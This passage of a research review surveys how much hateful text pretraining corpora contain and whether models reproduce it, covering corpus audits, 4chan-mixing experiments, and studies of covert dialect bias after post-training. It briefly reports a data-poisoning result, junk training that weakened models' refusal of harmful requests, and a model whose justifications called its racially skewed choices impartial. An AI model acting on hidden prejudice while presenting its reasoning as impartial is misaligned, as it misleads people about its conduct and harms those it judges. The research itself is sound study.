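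A small amount of hateful material could matter more for a subject the corpus rarely mentions. Kiwi Farms' users target individuals, and a few hundred abusive words could be most of what a corpus contains about someone with little other presence online. A tiny share of a corpus can also be harmful in other ways. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters. The experimenters designed those documents to do damage, though, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary forum threads.

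### Separating hatred from discussion of hatred

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish web pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it. The two can use many of the same words, as a history of lynching and a call for a lynching do. The paper defines five categories of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation and conspiracy theories), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Within each category, a page is "toxic" if it promotes the harm, "topical" if it discusses the harm without promoting it, and "safe" if it does neither. For example, an encyclopedia article about the history of US riots is topical, while a page that promotes racial hatred, endorses terrorism or is part of a harassment campaign is toxic.

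They wrote detailed instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o and had it label three million pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb (a more recent filtered crawl). The table gives the percentage of pages in each category, with toxic pages first and topical pages second.

| Category | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.3 / 2.8 | 0.3 / 3.5 |
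| Ideological harm | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 1.6 | 0.6 / 2.1 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 1.6 / 1.3 |
| All categories | 4.1 / 3.4 | 2.1 / 6.8 | 3.9 / 10.6 |

In the hate and violence category, pages that discuss the harm are 6 to 12 times as common as pages that promote it. A detector that flags pages by subject will therefore mostly flag news and history. The two filtered corpora contain a slightly larger share of hateful pages than the raw crawl. Their filters removed much of the pornography and many shopping pages, which left proportionally more news, politics and argument.

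To check GPT-4o's labels, two in-house experts labelled 491 pages, chosen to include many harmful ones. Precision is the share of flagged pages that were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of pages needing a flag that got one. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 for a perfect detector. For toxic pages of all kinds, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.83 and Perspective 0.63. GPT-4o did worse on hate, with a precision of 0.73, a recall of 0.61 and an F1 of 0.67. It found about 26 of the 43 hateful pages and wrongly flagged about 10 others. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower score to pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them.

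HarmFormer is a small model trained to reproduce GPT-4o's labels, because GPT-4o is too expensive to run on a whole corpus. It scored 0.85 on toxic pages overall but only 0.51 on hate, where it missed more than half of the pages GPT-4o had labelled as toxic. A developer who relied on it to filter a corpus would leave a lot of hateful text in. The percentages in the table come from GPT-4o, so HarmFormer's errors don't affect them.

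### Searching for known words and sites

Sampling gives a good estimate of the overall share of hateful material but can easily miss a rare cluster, such as one small forum. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, instead built a search index of whole corpora, including 1.5 terabytes of German, Swiss German, French and Italian web text prepared for a Swiss language model. They searched it for slurs and insults in each language. Terms from the German list had exact matches in about 5,300 documents on average, and the Italian average was similar. These averages may be too low, because the software stops counting at 10,000 matches by default.

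Someone still has to read the matches to judge whether they are hateful. One German search phrase, meaning roughly "shut your trap", led to a spoof encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it.

An auditor can also search a corpus for a list of known sites, such as hateful forums. In April 2026 DFRLab did this for propaganda, searching Common Crawl's index for sites linked to Russian and Chinese influence operations. The English-language site of the Pravda network, which republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk, had 37 archived articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

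They then checked whether the archived pages contained actual text. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of sites that distributes Chinese state media, did not, because Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that load the articles.

Finally, the researchers tested whether Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base would continue an article word for word when given its opening. It reproduced a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT almost exactly. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation's site, although the crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from that site. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. So finding a site in a crawl does not show that a given model learned from it.

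### The 2026 audit of Dolma

The newest audit, *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026), looks for extremist speech in Dolma, a corpus of three trillion English tokens built to train the open OLMo models. Four language models checked each of 200,000 randomly drawn documents against three published definitions of extremism. GPT-4o mini then rechecked every document they flagged.

Initially, the number of documents flagged depended heavily on the model. Under a definition that centres on hostility to an out-group, Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356 documents and Gemma 4 flagged 301. GPT-4o mini confirmed 286 of Llama's documents and 176 of Gemma's, which brought the two counts much closer.

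Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed. Ten contained extremist narratives, nine of them right-wing, and two of those openly called for violence. Another six were hate speech without such a narrative. The other 14 included news reports, angry partisan comments, and political texts from outside Europe and the English-speaking world that were impossible to judge without local knowledge. None of the 30 was jihadist, possibly because platforms remove that material more strictly.

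About half of the confirmed documents therefore seem to be extremist or hateful, which is roughly 100 in 200,000, or 1 in 2,000. Dolma has about five billion documents, excluding code, so the whole corpus would contain around 2.5 million such documents. Even if the audit overcounted tenfold, there would be 250,000.

The estimate's weak point is that an expert read only 30 texts. With 16 hits, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%, which would mean about 70 to 140 documents in the sample. Nikolaev and Mattheis call their estimate a lower bound because they couldn't recheck the documents that the models had rejected. The estimate also covers only the text left after cleaning. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the corpus had already gone through a toxicity filter trained on labelled forum comments.

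Two of the 200,000 documents in the audit came from Unicorn Riot's public archive of leaked Discord chats, and at least one of those was hateful or extremist. This confirms that text from closed extremist communities can enter a pretraining corpus through leaks, at least in the case of OLMo. Five documents, or 1 in 40,000, came from Kiwi Farms, whereas in C4 the site supplied only 1 token in 2.5 million. Documents and tokens aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a site's share of one corpus doesn't reliably predict its share of another.

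### Why the estimates differ

The published figures range from 0.05% to more than 16%, even though many of the corpora overlap.

| Audit | Corpus | What it counted | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | OpenWebText | Toxic, according to Perspective | 2.1% |
| *What's In My Big Data?* | OpenWebText | Toxic, according to another classifier | 16.5% |
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl | Hate speech, according to three detectors | 4.0–6.4% |
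| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl | Promotes hate or violence | 0.2% |
| Mendu and colleagues | C4 and FineWeb | Promotes hate or violence | 0.3% |
| Nikolaev and Mattheis | Dolma | Extremist or hateful, adjusted after expert reading | 0.05% |

False alarms probably explain much of the gap between the older and newer figures for hate. Let *p* be the true share of hateful pages, *r* the detector's recall and *f* the rate at which it flags harmless pages. The share it flags is then

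$$\text{flagged} = p\,r + (1-p)\,f$$

If 1 page in 2,000 is hateful, a detector that catches 80% of hateful pages but also flags 4% of harmless ones will flag about 4.04% of the corpus, and about 99 of every 100 flagged pages will be harmless. These numbers are invented, but they show how using a detector that seems fairly accurate can produce an estimate of 4% when only 0.05% of pages are hateful. Measuring rare content requires a detector with an extremely low false alarm rate, or a person who reads what it flags.

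Word lists and classifiers also give different results. In C4, *What's In My Big Data?* found toxicity in 5.75% of documents with a classifier and in 0.01% with a word list. C4's builders had already deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities (a rule that also removed harmless writing about minorities), so the study's word list matched few of the remaining pages. That list flagged about 17% of scientific papers, however, a higher share than in any of the web corpora, presumably because medical and social research uses many of the listed words. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) likewise found that books were the most toxic type of text it examined. General toxicity scores are therefore a poor measure of how much text comes from hateful groups.

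The measured share of toxic text also depends on the unit counted. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) scored passages of up to 100 tokens from the training data of its Gopher model, and Perspective rated 0.8% of them as toxic. If toxic passages were scattered at random, 7.7% of ten-passage pages would contain at least one. An audit that counts any page with a toxic passage could therefore report nearly ten times the share of one that counts passages. The actual difference is smaller because toxic passages cluster on the same pages.

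Some errors make the estimates too low. Extremists use coded language, such as triple parentheses around a name to mark its owner as Jewish, which a word list will miss. Some texts present extreme ideas in mild terms so that moderators don't remove them. Mendu and colleagues covered only English, as did the Dolma audit, so neither provides an estimate for other languages.

Counting hateful material by site address misses copies held elsewhere. Kiwi Farms, for example, appears in Dolma under two addresses, and a search for a closed forum's old address will miss any of its posts that survive in archives, leaks or quotations. In the Dolma audit, the most openly extremist sites supplied only one document each, and many of the other hateful texts came from comments on ordinary message boards and information sites. A search limited to known hateful sites would have missed most of those comments.

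### Closed commercial models

Outsiders cannot run these audits on the corpora behind closed commercial models. OpenAI disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data in 2023, and Gizmodo reports that the company cited the "competitive landscape" as its reason. Experts told The Washington Post that many companies don't document what their training data contains, even internally, for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted text.

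Nikolaev and Mattheis think it highly probable that most general-purpose models have trained on documents found in Dolma, because Dolma draws on sources that nearly everyone uses. That is a reasonable guess about individual pages, but it doesn't give the share of hateful text in a closed corpus. That share depends on which sites a company excludes, how strictly it filters, how much forum data it licenses and how often it repeats each source during training, none of which is public for the leading models.

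DFRLab's completion test is of limited use because it works best on base models, and companies rarely release large ones. The Llama model in its audit has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. A company could publish a useful estimate without revealing its corpus, by having experts read a random sample of flagged documents and reporting how many were hateful.

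## Do language models trained on hateful text reproduce it, and does later training undo it?

A language model trained on a lot of hateful text writes more toxic text than the same model trained without it. Later training can cut that toxicity sharply, and in one experiment it worked better on models whose original training data included some 4chan text. Stereotyped associations seem harder to remove. Several studies have found them in models that had already learned to describe every group politely, though the size of the effect in newer models and its source are less clear.

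### GPT-4chan and OPT

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and popular YouTuber, released GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, by training it further on about three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the forum 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and antisemitism. Kilcher then ran bots on the board that used the model to post about 15,000 messages in a day. Hugging Face, the site that hosted the model, soon blocked downloads.

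GPT-4chan shows that a model can imitate a hateful forum if it trains on that forum last. Like Gehman and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2, it provides little evidence about models trained on a mixed corpus in which such text is a small part. Kilcher also had no control, such as the same model fine-tuned on as many posts from a gardening forum, so we can't tell how much of the change came from hatred and how much from the general rudeness of anonymous forums.

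Meta's OPT is closer to normal practice, because its training data mixed Reddit comments with books, news and web pages. In the report *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) found that the largest version wrote toxic continuations more often than OpenAI's GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. It also showed more stereotype bias than GPT-3 on the CrowS-Pairs test, scoring 69.5 against 67.2. The researchers suspected the unmoderated Reddit text, but they didn't train a version without it, and OPT also differs from GPT-3 in its other data and its training procedure. PaLM doesn't fit their explanation well, since social media conversations made up about half of its training data and it was still less toxic than OPT.

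### Adding 4chan to a fixed corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the missing experiment three years later. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, they pretrained a series of small models from scratch, using the one-billion-parameter design of the open Olmo family. Every model was trained on the same C4 text, about 20 billion tokens. The researchers then added posts from 4chan's /pol/ board in steps of five percentage points, from none up to 25%, and trained each mixture twice from different random starting points. If the posts had replaced some of the C4 text instead, any harm might have come from the loss of ordinary text.

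The models continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. With no later treatment, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan in the training data rose to 20%. At a 10% share, toxicity was 49.50 on ToxiGen and 46.08 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 41.40 and 31.15 for the model trained only on C4.

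This is good evidence that text from a hateful forum causes toxic output even when it makes up only 10% of the training data. That share is still roughly 30 to 200 times what recent audits found, which was between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 300 documents, though not every 4chan post is hateful. Li and colleagues were also comparing a lot of hateful text with a little, rather than with none, because about 0.3% of the pages in C4, which the comparison model was trained on, promote hate or violence.

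They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

- Prompting puts an instruction to be respectful and unbiased in front of the text.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Preference training, in a form called direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better-rated answer more likely relative to the other.
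- Steering changes the model's internal signals while it writes, without changing its weights.

A model of this kind has several hundred attention heads, small components that carry information from one word to another. For each head, the researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish toxic from harmless text using only that head's output. They pick the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. To steer the model as it writes, they push the output of those heads in the non-toxic direction by a weak, medium or strong amount.

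The table gives results for the C4-only model first and the model with 10% 4chan data second. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Later treatment | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 / 29.07 | 31.00 / 24.84 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
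| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 / 37.62 | 28.00 / 25.78 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 / 27.45 | 29.67 / 13.02 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than the other model but was less toxic after every treatment. The difference was slight after supervised fine-tuning, at around two points, and large after preference training, which is much closer than steering to how companies make chatbots.

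The steering rows slightly overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because steering at the same strength damaged its general ability more. Strong steering raised its perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between) from 13.7 to 25.3, but raised the C4-only model's from 13.5 to only 17.8. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the C4-only model, since their losses are nearly equal (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). With weak steering, it has the better trade-off between toxicity and general ability on both benchmarks.

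Once 4chan's share of the training data passed 10%, toxicity after steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the C4-only model. Toxicity after preference training followed a similar pattern, rising on RealToxicityPrompts from 13.02 at a 10% share to 15.97 at 20%. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10% for every model, and think developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

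### Why exposure might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues explain the result by the way models store concepts. A concept such as toxicity seems to correspond roughly to a direction in the space of a model's internal signals. A model has to represent more concepts than that space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and pushing along one of them disturbs others. They measure this overlap, which they call entanglement, as

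$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. This is the concept's highest cosine similarity to any other concept, ignoring the sign.

They tested the idea on tiny artificial models that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Some overlap is then unavoidable, and even the best possible arrangement gives an average of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times 4}}\approx 0.43$$

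In practice the features averaged about 0.8. When the researchers sharply reduced the training data for some features, those features became more entangled than the rest, and restoring the data brought them back towards the average. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on very little toxic text will represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it will damage those concepts too.

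The evidence from the larger models is consistent with this but modest. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the C4-only model. The model trained with 4chan data also had more attention heads with unusually accurate probes, which matters because steering uses only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

A clearer concept of toxicity doesn't explain the rebound on its own. The models kept getting better at recognising toxic text as the share of 4chan rose to 25%, so steering should have kept getting easier too. Perhaps the tendency to write toxic text eventually outweighs the advantage of being able to locate it.

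Other limits matter more for applying the result. The models were very small and trained on a tiny fraction of the data used for a commercial model. All the toxicity scores come from Perspective, which agrees less well with human judgement on machine-written text than on web pages. The experiment also measured toxicity, not stereotypes, so it doesn't show that training on 4chan makes a model's associations fairer.

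### Partisan posts

Hostility towards outsiders is closer to group bias than general rudeness is. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) measured this hostility in 56 models. Each model wrote about 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and a separate classifier labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. In the base models, the odds of a negative sentence were 2.15 times as high after "They are" as after "We are". In sentences that people had written, drawn from four pretraining corpora, the ratio was 1.69. Most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average, as one would expect if they had learned the pattern from their training data.

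The researchers then fine-tuned three families of small models on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. The ratio rose from 1.82 to 6.50. If 20% of the "We are" sentences were negative, about 31% of the "They are" sentences would be negative before the fine-tuning and about 62% afterwards. Favouritism towards "we" also grew, but by less.

The study's most useful experiment removed sentences from the training data of the smallest GPT-2 model. Removing half of the negative sentences about "them", half of the positive ones about "us", or half of both barely changed the model's biases. Removing all of either kind reduced the biases more, and removing all of both brought them down to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it. This links the biases to those particular sentences. It also suggests that a model can learn hostility from a fraction of the hostile sentences in a corpus, at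 least when the corpus is as partisan as this one. However, the tweets came from ordinary partisans rather than hateful groups, and "they" could refer to anyone.

Later training reduced this bias but did not eliminate it. Hu and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were less hostile to outsiders than versions of the same size without that training, but no less favourable to insiders. In real conversations with ChatGPT, the model's "They are" sentences still had 1.40 times the odds of being negative, compared with 2.20 times for the users' own sentences.

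### Junk posts

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is widely reported and often mentioned alongside this work, although it was about junk text, not hatred. The study continued the pretraining of four models on Twitter/X posts and defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts were short and very popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while the control posts were long and had no engagement. Under the second, GPT-4o-mini picked out sensational or superficial posts, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories. Each model then had a short round of instruction training.

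Training on the short, popular junk posts clearly damaged Llama 3 8B. Its accuracy on a set of hard science questions was 57.2% after the junk posts and 72.1% after the control posts. Its score for complying with harmful requests was 88.8 out of 100 after the junk posts, 68.0 after the control posts and 61.4 without training on either. It also scored much higher for psychopathy on a personality questionnaire for language models, though it is hard to know what that means for a machine.

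The posts' content seems to have mattered less than their form. Under the second definition, which is based on content, the score for harmful requests was almost the same after training on junk posts (84.4) as after training on control posts (83.8), so both kinds of tweet had weakened the model's safeguards. When the researchers separated the two parts of the first definition, shortness alone raised the score by 28.6 points and popularity alone by 6.4. Hateful posts also tend to be short, so a study without a control group of equally short harmless posts could easily attribute an effect of length to hateful content.

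Further training only partly repaired the damage. Xing and colleagues gave the damaged Llama model ten times as many instruction examples as before, amounting to almost five times as many tokens as the junk, but it was still 17.4 points worse than the undamaged model on harmful requests. So a fairly small amount of text late in training can leave effects that ordinary later training doesn't remove. They didn't measure learned bias, so it's unknown whether the same is true of it.

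### Learning from votes without seeing the posts

Post-training can also introduce new bias. Many systems use a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that training can favour those with high scores. If the reward model was trained on data from a platform's users, their preferences can influence the language model even if it is not trained on any of their posts.

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) tested this with Reddit votes. They trained a small Llama model on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities in the Pushshift archive to predict whether a comment would reach at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. It was right 71% of the time. They then used its predictions as the reward for training six other models. In one version, these models trained on Reddit conversations. In the other, they trained on UltraChat, a collection of harmless chats, so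 that Reddit could influence them only through the reward.

The indirect version improved the models on most measures. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores showed less stereotyping than before in all six models. Toxicity fell in five and was practically unchanged in the sixth, whereas training directly on Reddit posts raised it in three of the six. The exception was racial bias, which didn't improve even when the posts were absent, and Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward model passed it on. Socioeconomic bias came mainly with direct exposure to Reddit.

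That conclusion is plausible but weakly supported. It rests on a chart of changes by type of bias, without published figures for race, and on CrowS-Pairs, which has many faulty sentence pairs. The study also has no comparison reward model trained on something other than Reddit. The Llama model had already learned from a huge web corpus before it saw any votes, so the racial bias may have come from there. The evidence for a loss of truthfulness is stronger. After the indirect training, all six models did worse on a test of common misconceptions and only slightly worse on a test of general knowledge. Something the reward model learned from the votes evidently carried over to these models without the posts themselves.

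### Does post-training remove associations or hide them?

The best-known evidence that post-training hides bias comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The study adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects or languages. The researchers gave models 2,019 tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English. For example, one version might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". They asked the models what a person who says this tends to be like, without mentioning race.

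For each adjective *x*, they compared the probability that the model gave it after the two versions of each tweet, and averaged over the *n* pairs:

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x\mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in African American English})}{p(x\mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in Standard American English})}$$

If "lazy" is always twice as likely after the African American version, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means dialect makes no difference. The researchers also asked the models about African Americans directly, to compare the overt stereotypes with these covert ones.

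GPT-4's strongest overt associations were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant, while its strongest covert ones were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. As a group, the models had covert associations more negative than any that Americans had reported about African Americans in psychologists' surveys going back to 1933. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in the dialect and 62.1% of the others.

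Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of the covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-3.5 also started from a newer base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, but it is hard to see why a newer base model would improve the overt stereotypes so much and not the covert ones. Larger models understood the dialect better but also showed more covert prejudice.

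Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the prejudice comes from web text that mocks the dialect, and argue that filters and human raters catch open racism but overlook this kind. This is a guess, because they didn't trace any association to particular documents. Mockery of the dialect appears on racist forums, but also in jokes, films and comments on ordinary sites.

Later work on open models supports the idea that post-training can miss, or even worsen, implicit bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model safe and helpful. The aligned version did better on questions that raised race explicitly but showed more bias in tests of implicit association. The study attributes this to the aligned model often failing to treat "black" and "white" as racial terms in ambiguous contexts, so its safeguards did not activate.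 Strengthening the racial meaning in the model's early layers reduced the bias. The reward models used in post-training may add to the problem. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), they often score white mainstream English higher than African American English and are about 4% less accurate on the latter.

### Dialect tests on newer models

Dialect still makes a difference in several models released since Hofmann's study. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the dialect test with the same 2,019 pairs on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model, all post-trained. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

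When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the standard versions higher on good traits and lower on bad ones, but many of the differences were small. The gap was moderate for how articulate the tweets seemed, at about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and close to zero for determination. When the models saw both versions together, the gaps mostly grew, and in DeepSeek-V3 they were about 50% larger on average. These larger gaps matter for hiring and similar uses, where a model may rank people against each other.

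Telling the models which dialect they were reading often widened the side-by-side gaps further. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that overt bias had faded, but I think the two results conflict less than they suggest. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, whereas this study labelled the dialect of a tweet that the model could also read. A model could have learned to praise the group and still rate the dialect lower. Some of the traits are also doubtful evidence of racial prejudice. A model that calls a slangy tweet less sophisticated than a crowdworker's tidy rewrite may be reacting to its informality, and the study did not test equally informal tweets by white writers for comparison.

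Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, measured how likely ten open models were to produce adjectives relevant to housing after 260 sentences in four varieties (Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin). Compared with the Standard American versions, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after African American English, about 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin and about 15% less likely after Nigerian Standard English. The direction was consistent across most of the models, but the effects were only modestly larger than those of trivial changes, such as replacing a person who likes red with one who likes blue.

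Their data also suggest a cause other than prejudice. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin were much harder for the models to predict than the two standard varieties, and the harder a variety was to predict, the more negative its adjectives were (a correlation of 0.92). That correlation is very weak evidence because it rests on only four varieties, one of which is the zero point by definition. But opposite adjectives sometimes rose together, whereas a stereotype should raise one and lower the other. After Nigerian Pidgin, both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely for a roommate, and after African American English, both "dirty" and "clean" did. These tests may therefore partly measure a model's general confusion about text it has rarely seen, which adding more text in the dialect would reduce but removing hateful posts would not.

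Evidence on commercial chatbots is thinner. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Claude Haiku was given 15 pairs of sentences, one in African American English and one in standard English, and had to choose between janitor and software engineer for each writer. It chose janitor for 14 of the 15 African American English sentences and 8 of the 15 standard ones. The gap is large, but 15 pairs are too few to estimate its size in general.

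These retests show that dialect effects survive post-training, but not whether it reduces them, because none compares a model before and after post-training. They also can't connect the effects to hateful text, because the researchers had no control over the models' training data. Li and colleagues' models would be well suited to testing that connection, since they differ only in how much 4chan text they were trained on, but the published tests on them cover toxicity and general ability.

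### When a model avoids the subject

Training a model not to judge people by race can produce a different kind of unequal treatment. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had recent OpenAI and Anthropic models guess which of two urns someone had drawn coloured chips from. Another participant reported the colour of a chip, and the model stated how reliable it thought the report was, where 0.5 meant ignoring the report altogether. The reports were actually true 80% of the time, and only the description of the participant changed.

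The widest gap came from a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, set to reason at length. It ignored 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% from those described as white. When it did weigh a report, it trusted the Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 against 0.81. The average reliability it gave them was still lower:

$$0.54\times 0.85+0.46\times 0.5\approx 0.69 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 0.91\times 0.81+0.09\times 0.5\approx 0.78$$

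An audit that left out the ignored reports would have found a small bias in favour of Black participants. The model's justifications often described its choice as impartial and made without regard to race.

Not all current models show this pattern. Claude Opus 5 never ignored a report, and a larger OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, ignored white participants more often than Black ones. Arnold and colleagues attribute the pattern to alignment, which is reasonable given the models' own justifications, but they tested no base models. The game also states race explicitly, so it doesn't measure the hidden associations examined in the dialect studies.

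Simple instructions made things worse. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, the smaller OpenAI model ignored between 63% and 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description. Feedback worked better. The researchers scored the stated reliability over 12 rounds and revealed after each one whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust had fallen below 0.02 in four of the five model set-ups tested.

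## Does the bias come from hateful groups or from ordinary text?

Ordinary text is enough to teach a model stereotypes about gender and occupations. In the closest available test, removing all of Reddit from a corpus barely changed a model's overall stereotyping scores. Hateful posts are a more plausible source of open hostility towards a group, but no published study seems to have traced such hostility from a large model back to particular hateful communities, and the methods for doing so are still unreliable.

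### The counterfactual

Suppose a model associates Muslims with violence, and its training corpus includes a thousand posts from an anti-Muslim forum. The model may have learned the association from those posts, or from the thrillers, encyclopedia articles about wars, and years of news about terrorism in the same corpus. To find out which, one would train the same model without the posts and see whether the bias changed.

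Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned this idea into a definition. If *B*(*C*) is the bias score of a model trained on corpus *C*, the contribution of a part *p* of that corpus is

$$\Delta_p B = B(C) - B(C \setminus p)$$

where the last term is the score after training on everything except *p*. If the score is 1.2 with the forum and 1.1 without it, the forum contributed 0.1. A negative contribution means that the text was holding the bias down.

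Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same text get slightly different scores. Removing a source has to change the score by more than that to show a real effect. Even then, if a forum and a newspaper archive each contain enough text to teach a stereotype, removing either one changes little, although removing both would reduce the bias. A source could therefore be harmful on its own even if removing it has almost no effect. This redundancy may be why removing half of the hostile sentences barely mattered in Hu and colleagues' experiment with partisan tweets.

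### Tracing a stereotype to newspaper articles

Retraining a model once for every document in a corpus would take far too long. Brunet and colleagues found a shortcut for GloVe word embeddings. The word counts behind these embeddings are the sum of the counts for each document, so it is easy to subtract one document. The method has five steps:

1. Train the embeddings on the whole corpus and calculate the effect size on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).
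2. Subtract one document's word counts from the total.
3. Estimate how the embeddings of the test words in that document would change. The estimate uses an influence function, a statistical formula for the effect of a small change in the data, and holds the model's other learned numbers fixed to save time.
4. Recalculate the effect size from the estimated embeddings, repeat this for every document, and rank the documents by their contributions.
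5. Remove the top-ranked documents, retrain from scratch, and compare the new effect size with the prediction.

The researchers used Simple English Wikipedia (29,344 articles, 17 million tokens) and 20 years of the New York Times (1.4 million articles, 976 million tokens). The main test measured whether science words were closer to male words and arts words closer to female words. The effect size was 0.96 for Wikipedia and 1.14 for the Times.

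Removing very few documents changed this. The table shows how the Wikipedia effect size changed after removing the documents that the method ranked highest, and after removing those chosen by a simpler method based directly on word counts. A fall of more than 100% means the association reversed.

| Articles removed | Chosen by influence | Chosen by word counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40% | −4% |
| 30 | −57% | −23% |
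| 100 | −147% | −50% |
| 300 | −187% | −67% |

In the newspaper corpus, removing 1,000 chosen articles, or 0.07% of the total, also reversed the association. Removing random articles did almost nothing. The predictions correlated almost perfectly with the results of retraining (*r*² was at least 0.985), though they underestimated the largest changes. Removing the top 10,000 articles also reduced the effect size in word2vec, a different type of embedding, from 1.35 to 0.11.

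The articles that increased the bias most were mainly about the work of male scientists and engineers. They included several obituaries of astronomers and a report headed "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", in which nearly all the new members were men. The articles that reduced the bias most included "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" and several reports on oestrogen research. None of these articles is hateful, but even an obituary that is fair to its subject can strengthen the association between men and science.

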